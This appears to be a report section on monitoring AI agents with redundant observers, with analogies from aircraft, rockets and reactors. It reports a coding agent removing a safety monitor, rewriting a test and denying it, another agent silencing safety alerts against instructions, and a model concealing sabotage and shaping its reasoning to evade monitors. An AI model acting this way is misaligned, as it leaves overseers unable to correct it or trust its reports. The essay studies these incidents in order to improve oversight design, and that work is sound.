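| Outcomes in the world | Whether the action had its intended effect | Harm that has not yet appeared, or what caused it |

An agent can misreport its work in its final output. In a case that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, an agent running on its GPT-6 Astra model removed a safety monitor while copying some code. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), the agent also replaced a test that required monitoring with one that required its absence. It reported that the work was done and, when the user asked, denied removing the monitor, although the changed files contained evidence that it had.

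Action logs work best when the action is plainly harmful. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), many highly destructive actions would be detectable without any view of the agent's reasoning. But if a model deliberately does badly on a safety test, its actions may look the same as those of a model that cannot do the task. Taylor and colleagues therefore describe monitoring only actions as a minimum for oversight that is not sufficient by itself.

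An agent's internal activations might reveal something that doesn't show in its actions or writing. Simple probes of those activations are starting to appear in commercial systems, but Taylor and colleagues consider the more advanced methods too immature for broad use where safety depends on them.

Outcomes can provide decisive evidence, but it often arrives too late. A company may not learn that it paid a fraudster until the real supplier complains. Even then, the missing money does not show whether the agent was deceived or dishonest.

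The first four vantage points all concern the agent, which limits what they can reveal about a false document. An agent that believes a forged invoice is real will write honest reasoning, take the usual actions and report them accurately. Its activations need not contain any sign of the forgery either. An observer with full access to the agent would still need to get the supplier's real bank details from another source.

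### How long written reasoning will be useful

Much recent work on oversight concerns *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts or answers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended monitoring this reasoning alongside other safety methods, but warned that monitoring misses some misbehaviour and may not stay useful.

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, measured how much it adds. They had a second model judge what an agent had done, and scored the judge by multiplying the share of real cases it detected by the share of innocent cases it cleared:

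$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{miss rate}) \times (1 - \text{false-alarm rate})$$

A judge that guesses by coin toss scores 0.25. In the tests, judges that read only the reasoning did substantially better than judges that read only the actions and final answers, and judges that read everything generally did best. The clearest misses came from tasks where the agent's tools had failed and it falsely claimed to have finished. Such a lie needs no planning, so the agent may never write about it.

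The advantage of reading an agent's reasoning can disappear when the agent tries to hide something. For the Astra system card, OpenAI gave Astra a coding task and a secret sabotage task, such as disabling a monitor, and told it to conceal the sabotage. Monitors that could read its actions caught far more sabotage than monitors that read only its reasoning. A highly sensitive monitor with access to both missed almost nothing, although in one example Astra diverted work to an unmonitored system by presenting the change as a permitted test.

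Astra is also much better at controlling its written reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated the lack of such control as reassuring, because a model that cannot shape its reasoning cannot easily disguise it. OpenAI tests this control by telling a model how to write its reasoning, for example without using certain words. Among reasoning texts of similar length, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. In one example, OpenAI asked Astra a history question and told it to think about something else. Astra's reasoning was about sunlight on a wooden desk, and it still answered correctly.

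OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less informative even when it wasn't told to hide anything, mainly because the reasoning was shorter and more often nearly empty. The gap narrowed when Astra reasoned for longer. Astra can also do more without any written reasoning. But OpenAI saw no sign that it could use unrelated text to hide reasoning it needed for a task, so harmful plans that require long reasoning should remain easier to detect.

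Astra's actions were easier to judge than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In one test, both models leaked confidential figures, and Astra's actions were easier to judge only because it hid the figures less skilfully. A better monitoring score therefore does not always mean that a model is more open.

Two later publications predict that the decline will continue. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicted that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. It based this on two indirect measures that it called imperfect, models' control over their reasoning and their ability without it. According to Inc. Russia's account of the study, models with more control were no better at evading monitors in some tests. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that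 several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening in its own testing.

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that experts disagree about whether future models will reason entirely in their internal state, which would leave no written reasoning to monitor. They also disagree about whether monitoring and blocking the models' actions would then be enough to prevent harm.

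Giving an observer more evidence can also make it miss more violations. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, describes a UK AISI simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of rule violations by GPT-6 Astra. The checker missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the action log, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's published account does not explain the increase or give the number of records, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The reasoning may have supplied plausible excuses, a risk Anthropic tries to avoid by withholding the agent's explanations from its auto-mode checker.

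The checker and the agent in that simulation came from the same model family, so they may also have shared blind spots, a possibility UK AISI raised. It could not use another developer's model because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's models. The test therefore cannot show whether an outside model would have found the same reasoning persuasive.

### Twelve monitors and three records

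Zanolini tested monitors that read separate records. Their task was to approve or block payments to fictional suppliers. All the monitors read the user's request, the proposed payment and a short justification written by the paying agent. Each also read one record sufficient to check the payment: the invoice e-mail, the company's supplier file or the supplier's portal.

Zanolini used four small models, each from a different developer: Llama 3.1, Ministral 3, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4. Pairing each model with each of the three records produced twelve monitors. This allows a direct comparison between different models reading the same record and one model reading different records.

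Each attack was meant to get either a fraudulent payment approved or a correct payment blocked. Some attacks falsified a record or added misleading text to it, which affected only the monitors that read that record. Others put misleading text in the justification, which all twelve monitors read. Zanolini repeated each attack on a set of payments and counted a monitor as reliably fooled if it gave the wrong verdict on at least half of them.

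Zanolini pre-registered both rounds of the study, fixing the hypotheses and pass criteria before querying the models. The pilot used 2,200 test cases. For this round, Zanolini assumed that attacks of both kinds would fool the same groups of monitors, but this assumption failed. The second round tested a revised hypothesis on 6,560 new cases with stronger attacks.

In both rounds, whenever an attack reliably fooled monitors into approving fraud, those monitors all read the same record. No misleading justification reliably fooled any monitor, even though every monitor read the justification. The most successful justification in the second round got its target monitor to approve only 8.3% of the frauds used to develop it. Across all the fraud cases, the monitors that wrongly approved a payment shared a record 99.9% of the time.

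Blocking correct payments was much easier. A misleading justification could make eight to ten of the twelve monitors reject a correct payment, whichever record they read. Ministral was the most vulnerable. All 38 texts aimed at one or two of the model families made it reject at least half of the correct payments, compared with 17 for Qwen, 9 for Llama and none for Gemma. When Zanolini hid the justification from the monitors, their error rates fell almost to the level without attacks.

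These patterns make it hard to combine the verdicts by counting votes. A falsified record can produce four wrong approvals, one from each model that reads it, so stopping the fraud requires a threshold of at least five approvals. But an attack that persuades eight to ten monitors to reject a correct payment leaves only two to four to approve it, so the same threshold would block that payment too.

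Under Zanolini's alternative, a payment goes through if monitors reading at least two different records approve it, so four approvals from monitors reading the same record are not enough. On attacks held back for testing, this rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments. The best voting rule, which gave more weight to monitors with better track records, blocked 7.4%. Both rules approved about 0.1% of the frauds. A simple majority blocked 57.1% of correct payments, but many of those payments were under attack, so the figure would be much lower in ordinary use.

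The advantage was 6.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 9.8. Zanolini also held out the attacks aimed at each of the four model families in turn, chose the voting weights using the remaining attacks, and tested on the ones held out. The advantage then fell to between 3.6 and 5.3 points, and three of the four results were below the five-point margin that Zanolini had set in advance as practically important.

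### The attack that no rule could handle

The study also asked whether any rule could withstand every attack that Zanolini measured. Let $M$ be the set of all monitors. Let $A$ be a set that one attack can fool into approving a bad payment, and $R$ a set that another attack can fool into rejecting a good one. A rule that makes neither kind of error exists only if

$$A \cup R \neq M$$

for every such pair. In other words, at least one monitor must lie outside both sets.

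A rule that uses only the monitors' verdicts cannot always make the right decision, however it weights them. For example, two language models might check payments by reading the invoice and the portal, while a conventional program checks the supplier file. One day, misleading text leads both models to reject a legitimate payment, and only the program approves it. On another day, someone falsifies the supplier file, and only the program approves a fraudulent payment. The verdicts are identical on both days, so no such rule can approve the first payment and refuse the second.

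One attack in the second round created the same problem among the twelve monitors. A misleading justification written to fool Gemma persuaded ten monitors to reject correct payments. Qwen and Gemma still approved them, but both read the invoice, so a falsified invoice could produce the same two approvals for a fraudulent payment. Several of the ten were fooled only 50–65% of the time, close to the cut-off, and the condition held in 75% of random resamples of the data. The condition still failed the test as Zanolini had defined it, and the paper reports a negative result for the twelve models.

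The remedy was a thirteenth monitor, a simple program that compares the payment with the supplier file field by field. It does not interpret text, so misleading text cannot change its verdict, although a falsified file still can. Under the Gemma attack, the program and the two invoice readers approved the correct payments, which brought the number of records behind the approvals to two. With the program included, the condition held for every measured attack. The two-record rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best vote.

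This works only if the program counts as a separate source of evidence, because in a simple vote the models that the attack had persuaded would outnumber it. The program can compare account numbers, but it cannot judge whether a contract clause is fair or whether a code change does what the user wanted. Zanolini concedes that if every record had matching fields, three such programs could do the whole job without AI monitors.

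### Stronger models reading the same records

Zanolini then gave a sample of the pilot's cases to larger models, without pre-registering these runs. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict in all 1,020 combinations of case and record. They were wrong exactly when the record was falsified. Earlier research found that models from different developers share some errors, but here they shared all of them because the false record determined the answer.

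These three models ignored the misleading text in the sample. Gemini 4 Argon did so with a single exception, but the open model DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected 45% of the correct payments that misleading justifications targeted. It was about as easy to mislead in this way as the small Qwen model, so size alone does not protect a monitor.

With Opus and Astra, counting records had no advantage over an ordinary vote of two out of three, because each model supplied one monitor per record and two approvals therefore always came from two different records. Requiring all three to approve was much worse. It blocked 31% of correct payments because one falsified record was enough to cause a rejection.

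Opus had a different weakness, rejecting 30% of correct payments when the invoice contained a line that looked like a trace of tampering, while Astra, Argon and DeepSeek rejected none. Suppose the invoice and the portal both look suspicious, a Claude monitor on each independently rejects 30% of correct payments, and a program checking the supplier file approves them all. Requiring approval from all three would let through $0.7^2 = 49\%$ of the correct payments, and requiring approval from any two would let through $1 - 0.3^2 = 91\%$.

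The study is a preprint by a single author on one artificial task, and part of its main result follows from the design. A monitor that never reads the invoice cannot be misled by it, so an attack on one record could only affect the monitors that read that record. Misleading text in the shared justification did not persuade monitors to approve fraud, which is more informative because the design did not guarantee it. Zanolini thinks it may have helped that the small models were instructed to compare every field. Other researchers have persuaded monitors of coding agents to approve harmful work, and if that happened here, errors would spread across monitors that read different records.

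The payment task also suits the method unusually well because three independent records contain the right answer. Many tasks have only one authoritative source, such as the user's own description of what a program should do. The monitors can check only whether a payment matches the records, so a dishonest employee's request would pass every check if its details were accurate.

### Any alarm, majority or unanimity

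Most systems have fewer observers than this, and nobody has measured which ones fail together. The designer still has to decide how many objections should stop an action. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them bad, and three observers check each action. The observers fail independently, and each misses 20% of bad actions and wrongly flags 5% of good ones.

If one objection is enough to raise an alarm, a bad action gets through only when all three observers miss it, which has a probability of $0.2^3 = 0.8\%$. A good action escapes an alarm only when all three clear it, with a probability of $0.95^3 = 85.7\%$. If the rule needs two objections, it catches a bad action with probability

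$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 89.6\%$$

and flags a good one with probability

$$0.05^3 + 3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 = 0.725\%$$

Unanimity, where all three must object, catches $0.8^3 = 51.2\%$ of bad actions and almost never flags a good one.

| Alarm rule | Bad actions caught (of 10) | False alarms (of 990) |
|---|---|---|
| Any observer objects | 9.9 | 141 |
| At least two object | 9.0 | 7 |
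| All three object | 5.1 | 0.1 |
| One observer, or three identical copies | 8.0 | 50 |

The majority rule misses fewer bad actions and raises fewer false alarms than a single observer. The choice between the other rules depends on how bad each error is. Raising an alarm on any objection, rather than a majority, catches about one more bad action but adds 134 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a missed bad action is about 140 times as bad as a false alarm. Requiring all observers to object, rather than a majority, removes about seven false alarms but misses nearly four more bad actions, so it makes sense only if a false alarm is more than half as bad as a missed bad action. Descriptions of these rules can be confusing because "all must approve" means the same as "any objection raises an alarm".

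The last row assumes that the copies always give the same verdict, so the choice of rule makes no difference. Observers that share only some of their errors also catch fewer bad actions together than independent ones would. Suppose one of the ten bad actions rests on a false document that all three observers trust, and each observer independently has a one-in-nine chance of missing each of the other nine, which keeps its overall miss rate at 20%. The any-objection rule then catches 9.0 bad actions instead of 9.9, and nearly all its misses come from the false document. Adding more observers that trust the document would not help, but adding one that reads a separate record might.

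The share of alarms that are false also depends on how rare bad actions are. If one action in 1,000 were bad, the majority rule would still raise about seven false alarms per 1,000 actions, and it would have a 90% chance of catching the bad one. Roughly eight in nine alarms would be false, even though each observer clears 95% of good actions.

### After the observers disagree

After an alarm, someone still has to decide what happens to the action, a step the tables leave out. The simplest approach is a safe default. In Zanolini's design, the system pays as soon as it has enough approvals and refuses if they have not arrived by a deadline. A monitor that crashes or returns an unreadable answer counts as not approving. Refusing by default suits payments because a late payment is usually easier to fix than a fraudulent one.

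A rejected payment may still be legitimate. Misleading text can cause many monitors to reject a payment, so even a large number of objections may be weak evidence against it. If the company automatically cut off every supplier whose payment its monitors rejected, an attacker could use the monitors to harm an honest supplier.

A further test can sometimes settle a disagreement, and the pattern of disagreement suggests which test to run. If every reader of the invoice approves and every reader of the supplier file objects, one of the records is probably wrong, and an employee can check by calling the supplier on a number obtained elsewhere. If readers of the same record disagree, the cause is more likely the models or misleading text they have read, and a program that compares the fields may be enough. When reviewers disagree about code, running it may settle the matter, as it would for the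 Open Library patch.

Some actions have neither a safe default nor a decisive test. An agent halfway through moving a company's database may leave it unusable if it stops and may destroy data if it continues. The check should happen before the move begins, while doing nothing is still safe, or after the company has a copy it can restore. Otherwise the designer has to decide in advance which error is worse and set the alarm rule accordingly.

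The remaining option is to ask a person, but a person can review only a limited number of alarms. Suppose the agent in the worked example takes its 1,000 actions in a day, and a reviewer who always judges correctly spends five minutes on each alarm. The reviewer can check 84 alarms in seven hours, but the any-objection rule raises 151. If the reviewer picks from them at random, they find only 5.5 of the bad actions on average, compared with the 9.0 that the majority rule would have caught. The other 67 flagged actions either join a growing queue or go ahead unchecked.

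Sorting the alarms largely solves this problem. If the reviewer starts with the 16 actions that received two or more objections and spends the rest of the day on those with one, they find 9.4 bad actions in the same time. Sorting does not help with a monitor that objects to nearly everything, such as the general monitor that raised alarms on most of the Seaquest programs that still worked. An attacker who can get monitors to reject good actions can also use up the reviewer's time on those actions.

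OpenAI sorts the alerts from its monitoring system by priority, and only the highest level, P0, pages its security team immediately. This protects the team's time, but a serious incident rated below P0 won't get the team's immediate attention. In the sabotage tests, OpenAI found that Astra had some success in avoiding a P0 rating. When the Astra agent removed the safety monitor during ordinary work, the incident was not rated P0 either, and no automatic system stopped the run.

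In the other incident that Help Net Security describes, a researcher had told an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol not to post messages in Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent first concluded that this did not apply to safety alerts, then reversed that conclusion and ordered a subagent to suppress them. The subagent emptied the alerts' recipient lists, so the monitor kept recording its findings but nobody was notified. More accurate observers would not have helped, because the agent they were watching could change who received their alerts. OpenAI has since instructed a separate reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring, and plans to shut down workloads that lack adequate monitoring.

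An alert is of little use if the person who receives it cannot stop the system. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* reports that, in the public record on AI companies' internal controls, a named role can approve a model for temporary use before an audit is complete, but no named role is responsible for withdrawing it. A company may have assigned that job without disclosing it, but an outside observer that found a fault would not know whom to tell.

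## Diverse redundancy in aircraft, rockets and nuclear plants

An alarm can go unheard, so aircraft designers let the monitor disconnect a faulty system itself. On an Airbus airliner, one half of each flight computer monitors the other half and can disconnect the whole computer without human approval. Aircraft, rockets and nuclear plants have also had deliberately different backups for decades, so their designers have an operating record that AI developers do not yet have.

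### How an Airbus checks its flight computers

On older airliners, cables and pulleys link the pilot's controls to the movable surfaces on the wings and tail. In a *fly-by-wire* aircraft, computers read the controls and send electrical commands to the actuators that move the surfaces. Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris explain in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* how their company guards against a computer that sends a wrong command.

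Each computer has a command channel, which works out how a control surface should move, and a monitoring channel, which checks the result. The channels have their own processors, memory and power supplies, and they run different software. If their results differ significantly, the channel that detects the difference cuts the computer's links to the rest of the aircraft. Another computer is already running and takes over almost at once, so nobody has to establish which channel was wrong. On the A340-600, any one of four computers can fly the aircraft. A primary computer called PRIM1 normally controls pitch. If it fails, PRIM2 takes over, and if that fails too, one of two secondary computers (SECs) does.

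The two channels share the same basic hardware design, so a flaw in a chip could disable both. Airbus therefore makes the SECs different from the PRIMs. On the A380, they have different processors, code-generation tools and specifications. The SECs also leave out refinements such as the protections that keep a pilot from stalling the aircraft, and Traverse and colleagues consider them more robust because they are simpler.

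Airbus used to rely on its two design teams choosing components separately. As the number of electronics suppliers fell, separate teams became more likely to pick some of the same parts, so the teams now agree to pick different ones. Knight and Leveson had kept their students apart in the hope of getting different programs, but keeping Airbus's teams apart would have made their choices overlap more. The different computers can still come from one company, as Thales supplies both types for the A320.

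Two flights showed why the secondary computers were needed. On an A320, the air conditioning failed and the heat disabled both primary computers, because a batch of them contained a component with the wrong temperature range. On an A340, an unusual failure of one component temporarily disabled all three primary computers. In each case the secondary computers were still available. Both faults were in hardware, so these flights provide little evidence about the value of separately written software.

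The wider safety record is good, but it cannot prove that aircraft meet the regulatory target. Regulators want the probability of a catastrophic combination of failures to be about one in a billion per flight hour. By the mid-2000s, fly-by-wire Airbuses had flown more than 40 million hours. Even with no catastrophic control failure in that time, the data would only rule out, at 95% confidence, rates above about 75 in a billion per flight hour.

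Different computers can also act on the same bad data. In 2008, a faulty air-data unit on a Qantas A330 repeatedly sent false values to the primary computers, causing false stall and overspeed warnings (passage reproduced in Cousot, 2009). The computers then pushed the nose down, injuring more than a hundred people. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report traced the nose-down command to a rule for filtering sensor readings, which failed when false spikes arrived at a particular interval. The monitoring channels did not prevent the command. Writing the software twice gives little protection against a flawed rule that both versions must follow.

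### Boeing's vote and the Shuttle's fifth computer

The Boeing 777 has three primary flight computers, each with three processing lanes, according to *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001). The lanes in each computer compare their outputs, and two can outvote the third and declare it failed. The three computers then compare their commands for each actuator, and all of them send the middle value. If they calculate 4, 4.1 and 12 degrees, they all send 4.1, but if two make the same mistake and calculate 12, they all send 12.

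Bartley calls the nine lanes identical, while the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems reports that the 777 has dissimilar processors. Both can be true if the lanes do the same job on different chips. Boeing also kept a simpler fallback in which separate, mainly analogue units operate the control surfaces without the primary computers.

Four of the Space Shuttle's five computers ran identical software, and the fifth ran a separately written backup that an astronaut could switch to by pressing a button. Sklaroff's *Redundancy Management Technique for Space Shuttle Computers* describes how the redundant set detects a failed computer and identifies it to the crew. Comparing outputs works well for finding a broken machine, because its output differs from the others, but it misses a bug that all four share, because their outputs still agree. IBM wrote the main software and Rockwell wrote the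 backup, which covered launch and re-entry but not the full mission.

No crew ever pressed that button in flight, so the 135 missions don't show how well the backup would have worked. In April 1981, NASA postponed the first launch by two days because the backup computer could not synchronise with the other four. John Garman, a NASA software manager, traced the problem in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (1981) to a timing error in the main software, which had about a 1 in 67 chance of appearing each time the computers started up. The backup contained different code, but the error still affected it because it had to monitor the computers it was meant to replace.

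### Ariane 5 and the identical backup

The European rocket Ariane 5 had two inertial reference units, which measured its position and movement. The units had identical hardware and software, and one was active while the other ran as a backup. Both shut down about 37 seconds into the rocket's first flight, on 4 June 1996.

The inquiry board, chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the failure to a routine that aligned the units before launch. Engineers had reused the routine from Ariane 4, where there was a reason to keep it running until about 40 seconds into the flight, but on Ariane 5 it served no purpose after lift-off. It converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity much faster than Ariane 4, so the number exceeded that limit.

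The backup unit failed first, and the active unit failed for the same reason within a tenth of a second, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. After failing, the active unit sent out diagnostic data. The main computer read this as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles hard, and the rocket turned sharply into the airflow and broke up.

Shutting down a faulty unit is sensible if faults are random, since the other unit probably still works. The board criticised a design culture that had prepared only for random hardware failures. It recommended that engineers assume software is faulty until the best available methods show it is correct.

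Separately written software would have saved the rocket if the second team had handled the large number safely, as some teams probably would have. But the specification for the units left out Ariane 5's trajectory, so a second team would have had the same misleading information about how large the number could get. Rosen (2003), in a newsgroup discussion, blamed the original programmers for not indicating that the code was valid only for Ariane 4. A test with the new trajectory would have exposed the fault in both units without a second version of the software.

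### The beta factor

Nuclear engineers estimate how often backups fail together using a method that separates the cause of a failure from the *coupling factor* that spreads it. O'Connor and Mosleh's *A General Cause Based Methodology for Analysis of Common Cause and Dependent Failures* gives the example of an Eastern Air Lines jet that lost oil from all three engines because mechanics had left out the same seals on each. The missing seals were the cause, and the shared maintenance was the coupling factor.

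The simplest model uses one number, the *beta factor* $\beta$, which is the share of a component's failures that also disable its twin. If each component fails with probability $Q$, the pair fails with probability

$$P = \beta Q + \big((1-\beta)Q\big)^2$$

The first term covers common causes, and the second covers two separate failures that coincide by chance. With $Q = 0.001$ and $\beta = 5\%$, the first term is 0.00005 and the second is 0.0000009. The pair fails about 50 times in a million demands, compared with once in a million if the failures were independent.

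| Arrangement | Failures per 100,000 demands |
|---|---|
| One component | 100 |
| Identical pair, β = 20% | 20 |
| Identical pair, β = 5% | 5.1 |
| Three identical components, β = 5% | 5.0 |
| Identical pair, β = 5%, each component twice as reliable | 2.5 |
| Independent pair | 0.1 |

A third identical component adds almost no reliability, because in the model a common cause disables all of them. Making each component twice as reliable halves the pair's failures, and halving beta would roughly halve them too.

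Real values vary by component. Fleming and Mosleh (1985) reviewed American reactor records for the Electric Power Research Institute and put the average at about 10%, with about 5% for diesel generators and 19% for the breakers that shut a reactor down. In February 1983, both of these breakers at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed to open automatically, and the operators had to shut the reactor down by hand.

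These numbers come from identical components, and O'Connor and Mosleh object that analysts then transfer them to plants with different defences. Their model calculates the probability of a common failure as $p\eta$, where $\eta$ is the probability that a cause reaches the second component and $p$ is the probability that a component exposed to that cause fails. For example, if a mechanic repeats a mistake on half of the second engines, and the mistake disables one engine in ten, the probability of a common failure is 5%. An airline can lower $\eta$ by assigning a different mechanic to the second engine, or lower $p$ by using an engine that tolerates the mistake.

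### Different ways to shut down a reactor

Reactor designers can go further than building two versions of one device by having one channel shut the reactor down because of temperature and another because of pressure. In Canada's CANDU reactors, two different computer systems trigger separate shutdown mechanisms. Bishop (1995) points out in *Review of Software Design Diversity* that the systems' outputs therefore don't need to be put to a vote.

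Even channels built differently may be prone to failing in the same emergencies. In *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004) studied a reactor protection system with software in one channel and only hardware in the other. Engineers could estimate how often the hardware failed in each type of emergency, but they had only an overall failure rate for the software. They show how to calculate the worst-case probability of both channels failing together by assuming that the software's failures are concentrated in the emergencies where the hardware fails most often.

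For example, let the software and the hardware each fail on 0.1% of emergencies. The hardware fails on 0.05% of the common type, which makes up nine tenths of emergencies, and on 0.55% of the rare type. If all the software's failures fall on the rare type, it fails on 1% of those, and the joint failure probability is

$$0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.0055 = 0.0000055$$

This is 5.5 times the figure for independent failures, but about a ninth of the figure for the identical pair with a beta of 5%. If the hardware were equally reliable in every emergency, the software's pattern of failures would not matter. The calculation assumes that the two channels fail independently within each type of emergency.

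Regulators disagree about how different redundant systems must be. Since 1993, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has expected designers to analyse what would happen if one software fault disabled a digital safety system, and to provide a different means of protection where the fault could defeat a safety function. In 2023 it began allowing designers to use risk analysis to justify other measures and, in some cases, to omit a different automatic backup. The aviation standard DO-178B has never required different software. In a passage quoted by the National Academies Press, it describes the resulting protection as "not usually measurable". Airbus therefore used different computers in addition to the strictest development process.

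### Can redundancy backfire?

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra safeguards can make a system less safe. He focused on a proposal to protect nuclear sites with more guards. If one guard in a thousand would help a thief, a site with 10 guards has about a 1% chance of employing such a guard, and a site with 100 has nearly a 10% chance. An insider who knows the defences might defeat all the honest guards at once.

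Safety equipment can also cause accidents. Designers had added a metal plate to the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit as a safety feature. In 1966, the plate came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

The usual defence of redundancy is mathematical. If either of two channels can shut down a reactor, the pair will fail no more often than the better channel alone (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, *Design Diversity*, 2001). This assumes that adding the second channel leaves the first one unchanged. CANDU's separate mechanisms nearly meet that condition. The assumption fails when the added safeguard is a guard with keys to the whole site, or a plate that can come loose in the coolant.

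Sagan also worried that people do less when others share the job. Engineers might test a monitoring channel less carefully because it has a backup, although the backup does not affect the channel itself. His remaining concern was that organisations use extra safety as a reason to take more risk.

The development of the 777 offers some evidence of this. Boeing had planned to begin flight tests with finished flight-control software, but in March 1993 it told the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the software would not be ready. The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995), citing unnamed FAA officials and programme workers, reports that Boeing argued the aircraft had so many layers of backup that changing the plan wouldn't matter. Boeing declined to be interviewed. The final version of the key software arrived 11 months late, four weeks before the first delivery. The FAA's experts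 acknowledged the pressure to meet the date but considered the changes reasonable, and a senior FAA official called the 777 the most reliable aircraft ever delivered. Boeing might have changed the plan even with fewer backups, so the case is stronger evidence that redundancy was used to justify a risk than that it caused Boeing to take one.

Aviation sets written limits on how much redundancy an operator may use up. An airline can fly a 777 for ten days with two of its nine flight-computer lanes out of service, provided they are in different computers, or for one day with a whole computer out. On the A340-600, three computers would meet the safety target for pitch control, and Airbus added a fourth so that the aircraft could take off with one broken. In both cases the backup improves punctuality as well as safety, but the operator does not decide alone how much of it can be out of service.

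### Two versions or one better version

A pair of components with a beta factor of 5% is about as reliable as a single component that fails a twentieth as often as either member of the pair. With a beta factor of 20%, the single component only has to fail about a fifth as often. Two copies of the same program have a beta factor of nearly 100% for design faults, so any improvement to the program improves reliability more than the second copy does.

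For separately written programs, Littlewood and colleagues offer a similar rule. Let $p_i$ be the chance that a team's program contains fault $i$, and $q_i$ the share of inputs on which that fault causes a failure. If faults arise independently and affect separate inputs, one program fails at an average rate of $\sum p_i q_i$, and two fail together at

$$\sum p_i^2 q_i \le p_{\max} \sum p_i q_i$$

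where $p_{\max}$ is the chance of the most likely fault. If no fault has more than a 10% chance of appearing, a second program cuts failures at least tenfold. If one misunderstanding turns up in half of all programs, the rule guarantees only a factor of two.

The comparison also depends on whether the system can safely stop. Bishop calculates the chance that a group of programs handles every input safely, on the pessimistic assumption that faulty programs always fail together:

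| Chance that one program has no faults | Majority of three | Pair that shuts down on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 75% | 84% | 94% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

A reactor can use the pair, which is safer than the trio and needs one fewer program. An aircraft in flight has no safe state in which to stop (Sommerville, 2004), so it needs a system that can keep it flying. If each program is 90% reliable, buying three instead of one reduces the risk of failure from 10% to about 3%. A single program would be the better purchase if the same money could make it more than 97% reliable.

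Experiments have not settled which option is usually better. Littlewood and colleagues cite Les Hatton's argument that combining programs improves reliability more than better development methods usually do, and that the gain should grow as programs improve. In Knight and Leveson's data, the more reliable programs did gain more from being combined, but in NASA's data, combining programs helped less under conditions where the individual programs were more reliable.

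Boeing may have faced this choice on the 777. In the newsgroup thread *Ada / Boeing 777*, Ward (1996) recounts a magazine report that three teams began writing the software in different languages. After 18 months, two teams stopped and became testers for the third, reportedly because the experts needed to work together. Ward found that reason unconvincing, and the story is second-hand.

A second program can also justify its cost by exposing faults before the system enters service. In a follow-up to a European experiment with reactor software, comparing the outputs of different versions exposed 31 of 33 distinct faults. Mistakes in the specification are harder to catch this way. Specification faults made up 12 of the 104 faults in a German experiment that Bishop reviews, but 10 of the 18 that survived acceptance testing. By that stage, money may be better spent on improving the specification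 than on another program. Bishop considers both different software and careful quality control necessary for high reliability.

### What carries over to AI

Airbus's secondary flight control computer (SEC) is a good model for an AI observer. It does fewer things than the primary computer (PRIM) it backs up, works in a different way, and can take control itself. The field-by-field program in Zanolini's payment study followed the same principle. A second large model with the same broad instructions is more like another PRIM.

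Choosing how two systems differ is harder with AI models than with flight computers. Airbus can specify two different processors and inspect both designs, but a developer who buys access to two models usually can't see what training data they have in common.

Airbus also writes its specifications in a formal language, so its engineers can define what counts as a significant disagreement. A request to a coding agent is rarely precise enough for that. Bishop describes a railway signalling problem in which a controller may stop either of two trains, so two correct programs can disagree. Two reviewers of a patch will often disagree without either being wrong, so a rule that halts work whenever they differ would stop a lot of good work.

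The concept of the beta factor applies to AI, but its published values do not, because they are based on years of failures in components that changed slowly, and a developer may replace a model within months. The values are also based on accidental failures, whereas an attacker can deliberately create a common cause that is rare in ordinary use.

Regulators certify aircraft software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine, according to *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*. Similarly, a checker's measured performance with one combination of agent, tools and fallback may not hold with another. Some agents can stop safely, as a reactor can, but others are more like an aircraft in flight, which cannot.

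Aircraft engineers have not settled these questions about their own use of AI. In his May 2026 slides, *(Careful) Disruption for Safety*, Traverse sketched roles for AI in the cockpit, from an adviser that handles radio messages to a last-resort system that devises a way out of an emergency. For a role between these two, a virtual co-pilot, he listed voting as a possible safeguard, with a question mark after it.

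## Second readers, inspectors and paid auditors

Airliners have a co-pilot as a second observer. Hospitals and regulators also use second observers, and some have measured how much the second observer adds. A second observer may help simply by looking again, by having different evidence, or by having no reason to hide bad news. Most inspections combine these factors, but a few studies come close to varying them one at a time.

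### A second pair of eyes

In breast screening, a reader, usually a radiologist, examines mammograms (breast X-rays) and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. European programmes normally have two readers examine each set. Both have similar training and see the same images, so the second reader adds little beyond a repeat examination.

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect of a second reader in 99,013 Dutch screening examinations. Neither reader saw the other's verdict, and a woman was sent for tests if either reader recalled her.

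| | First reader | Added by second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 2,928 | 612 |
| Cancers found | 616 | 82 |
| False alarms | 2,312 | 530 |
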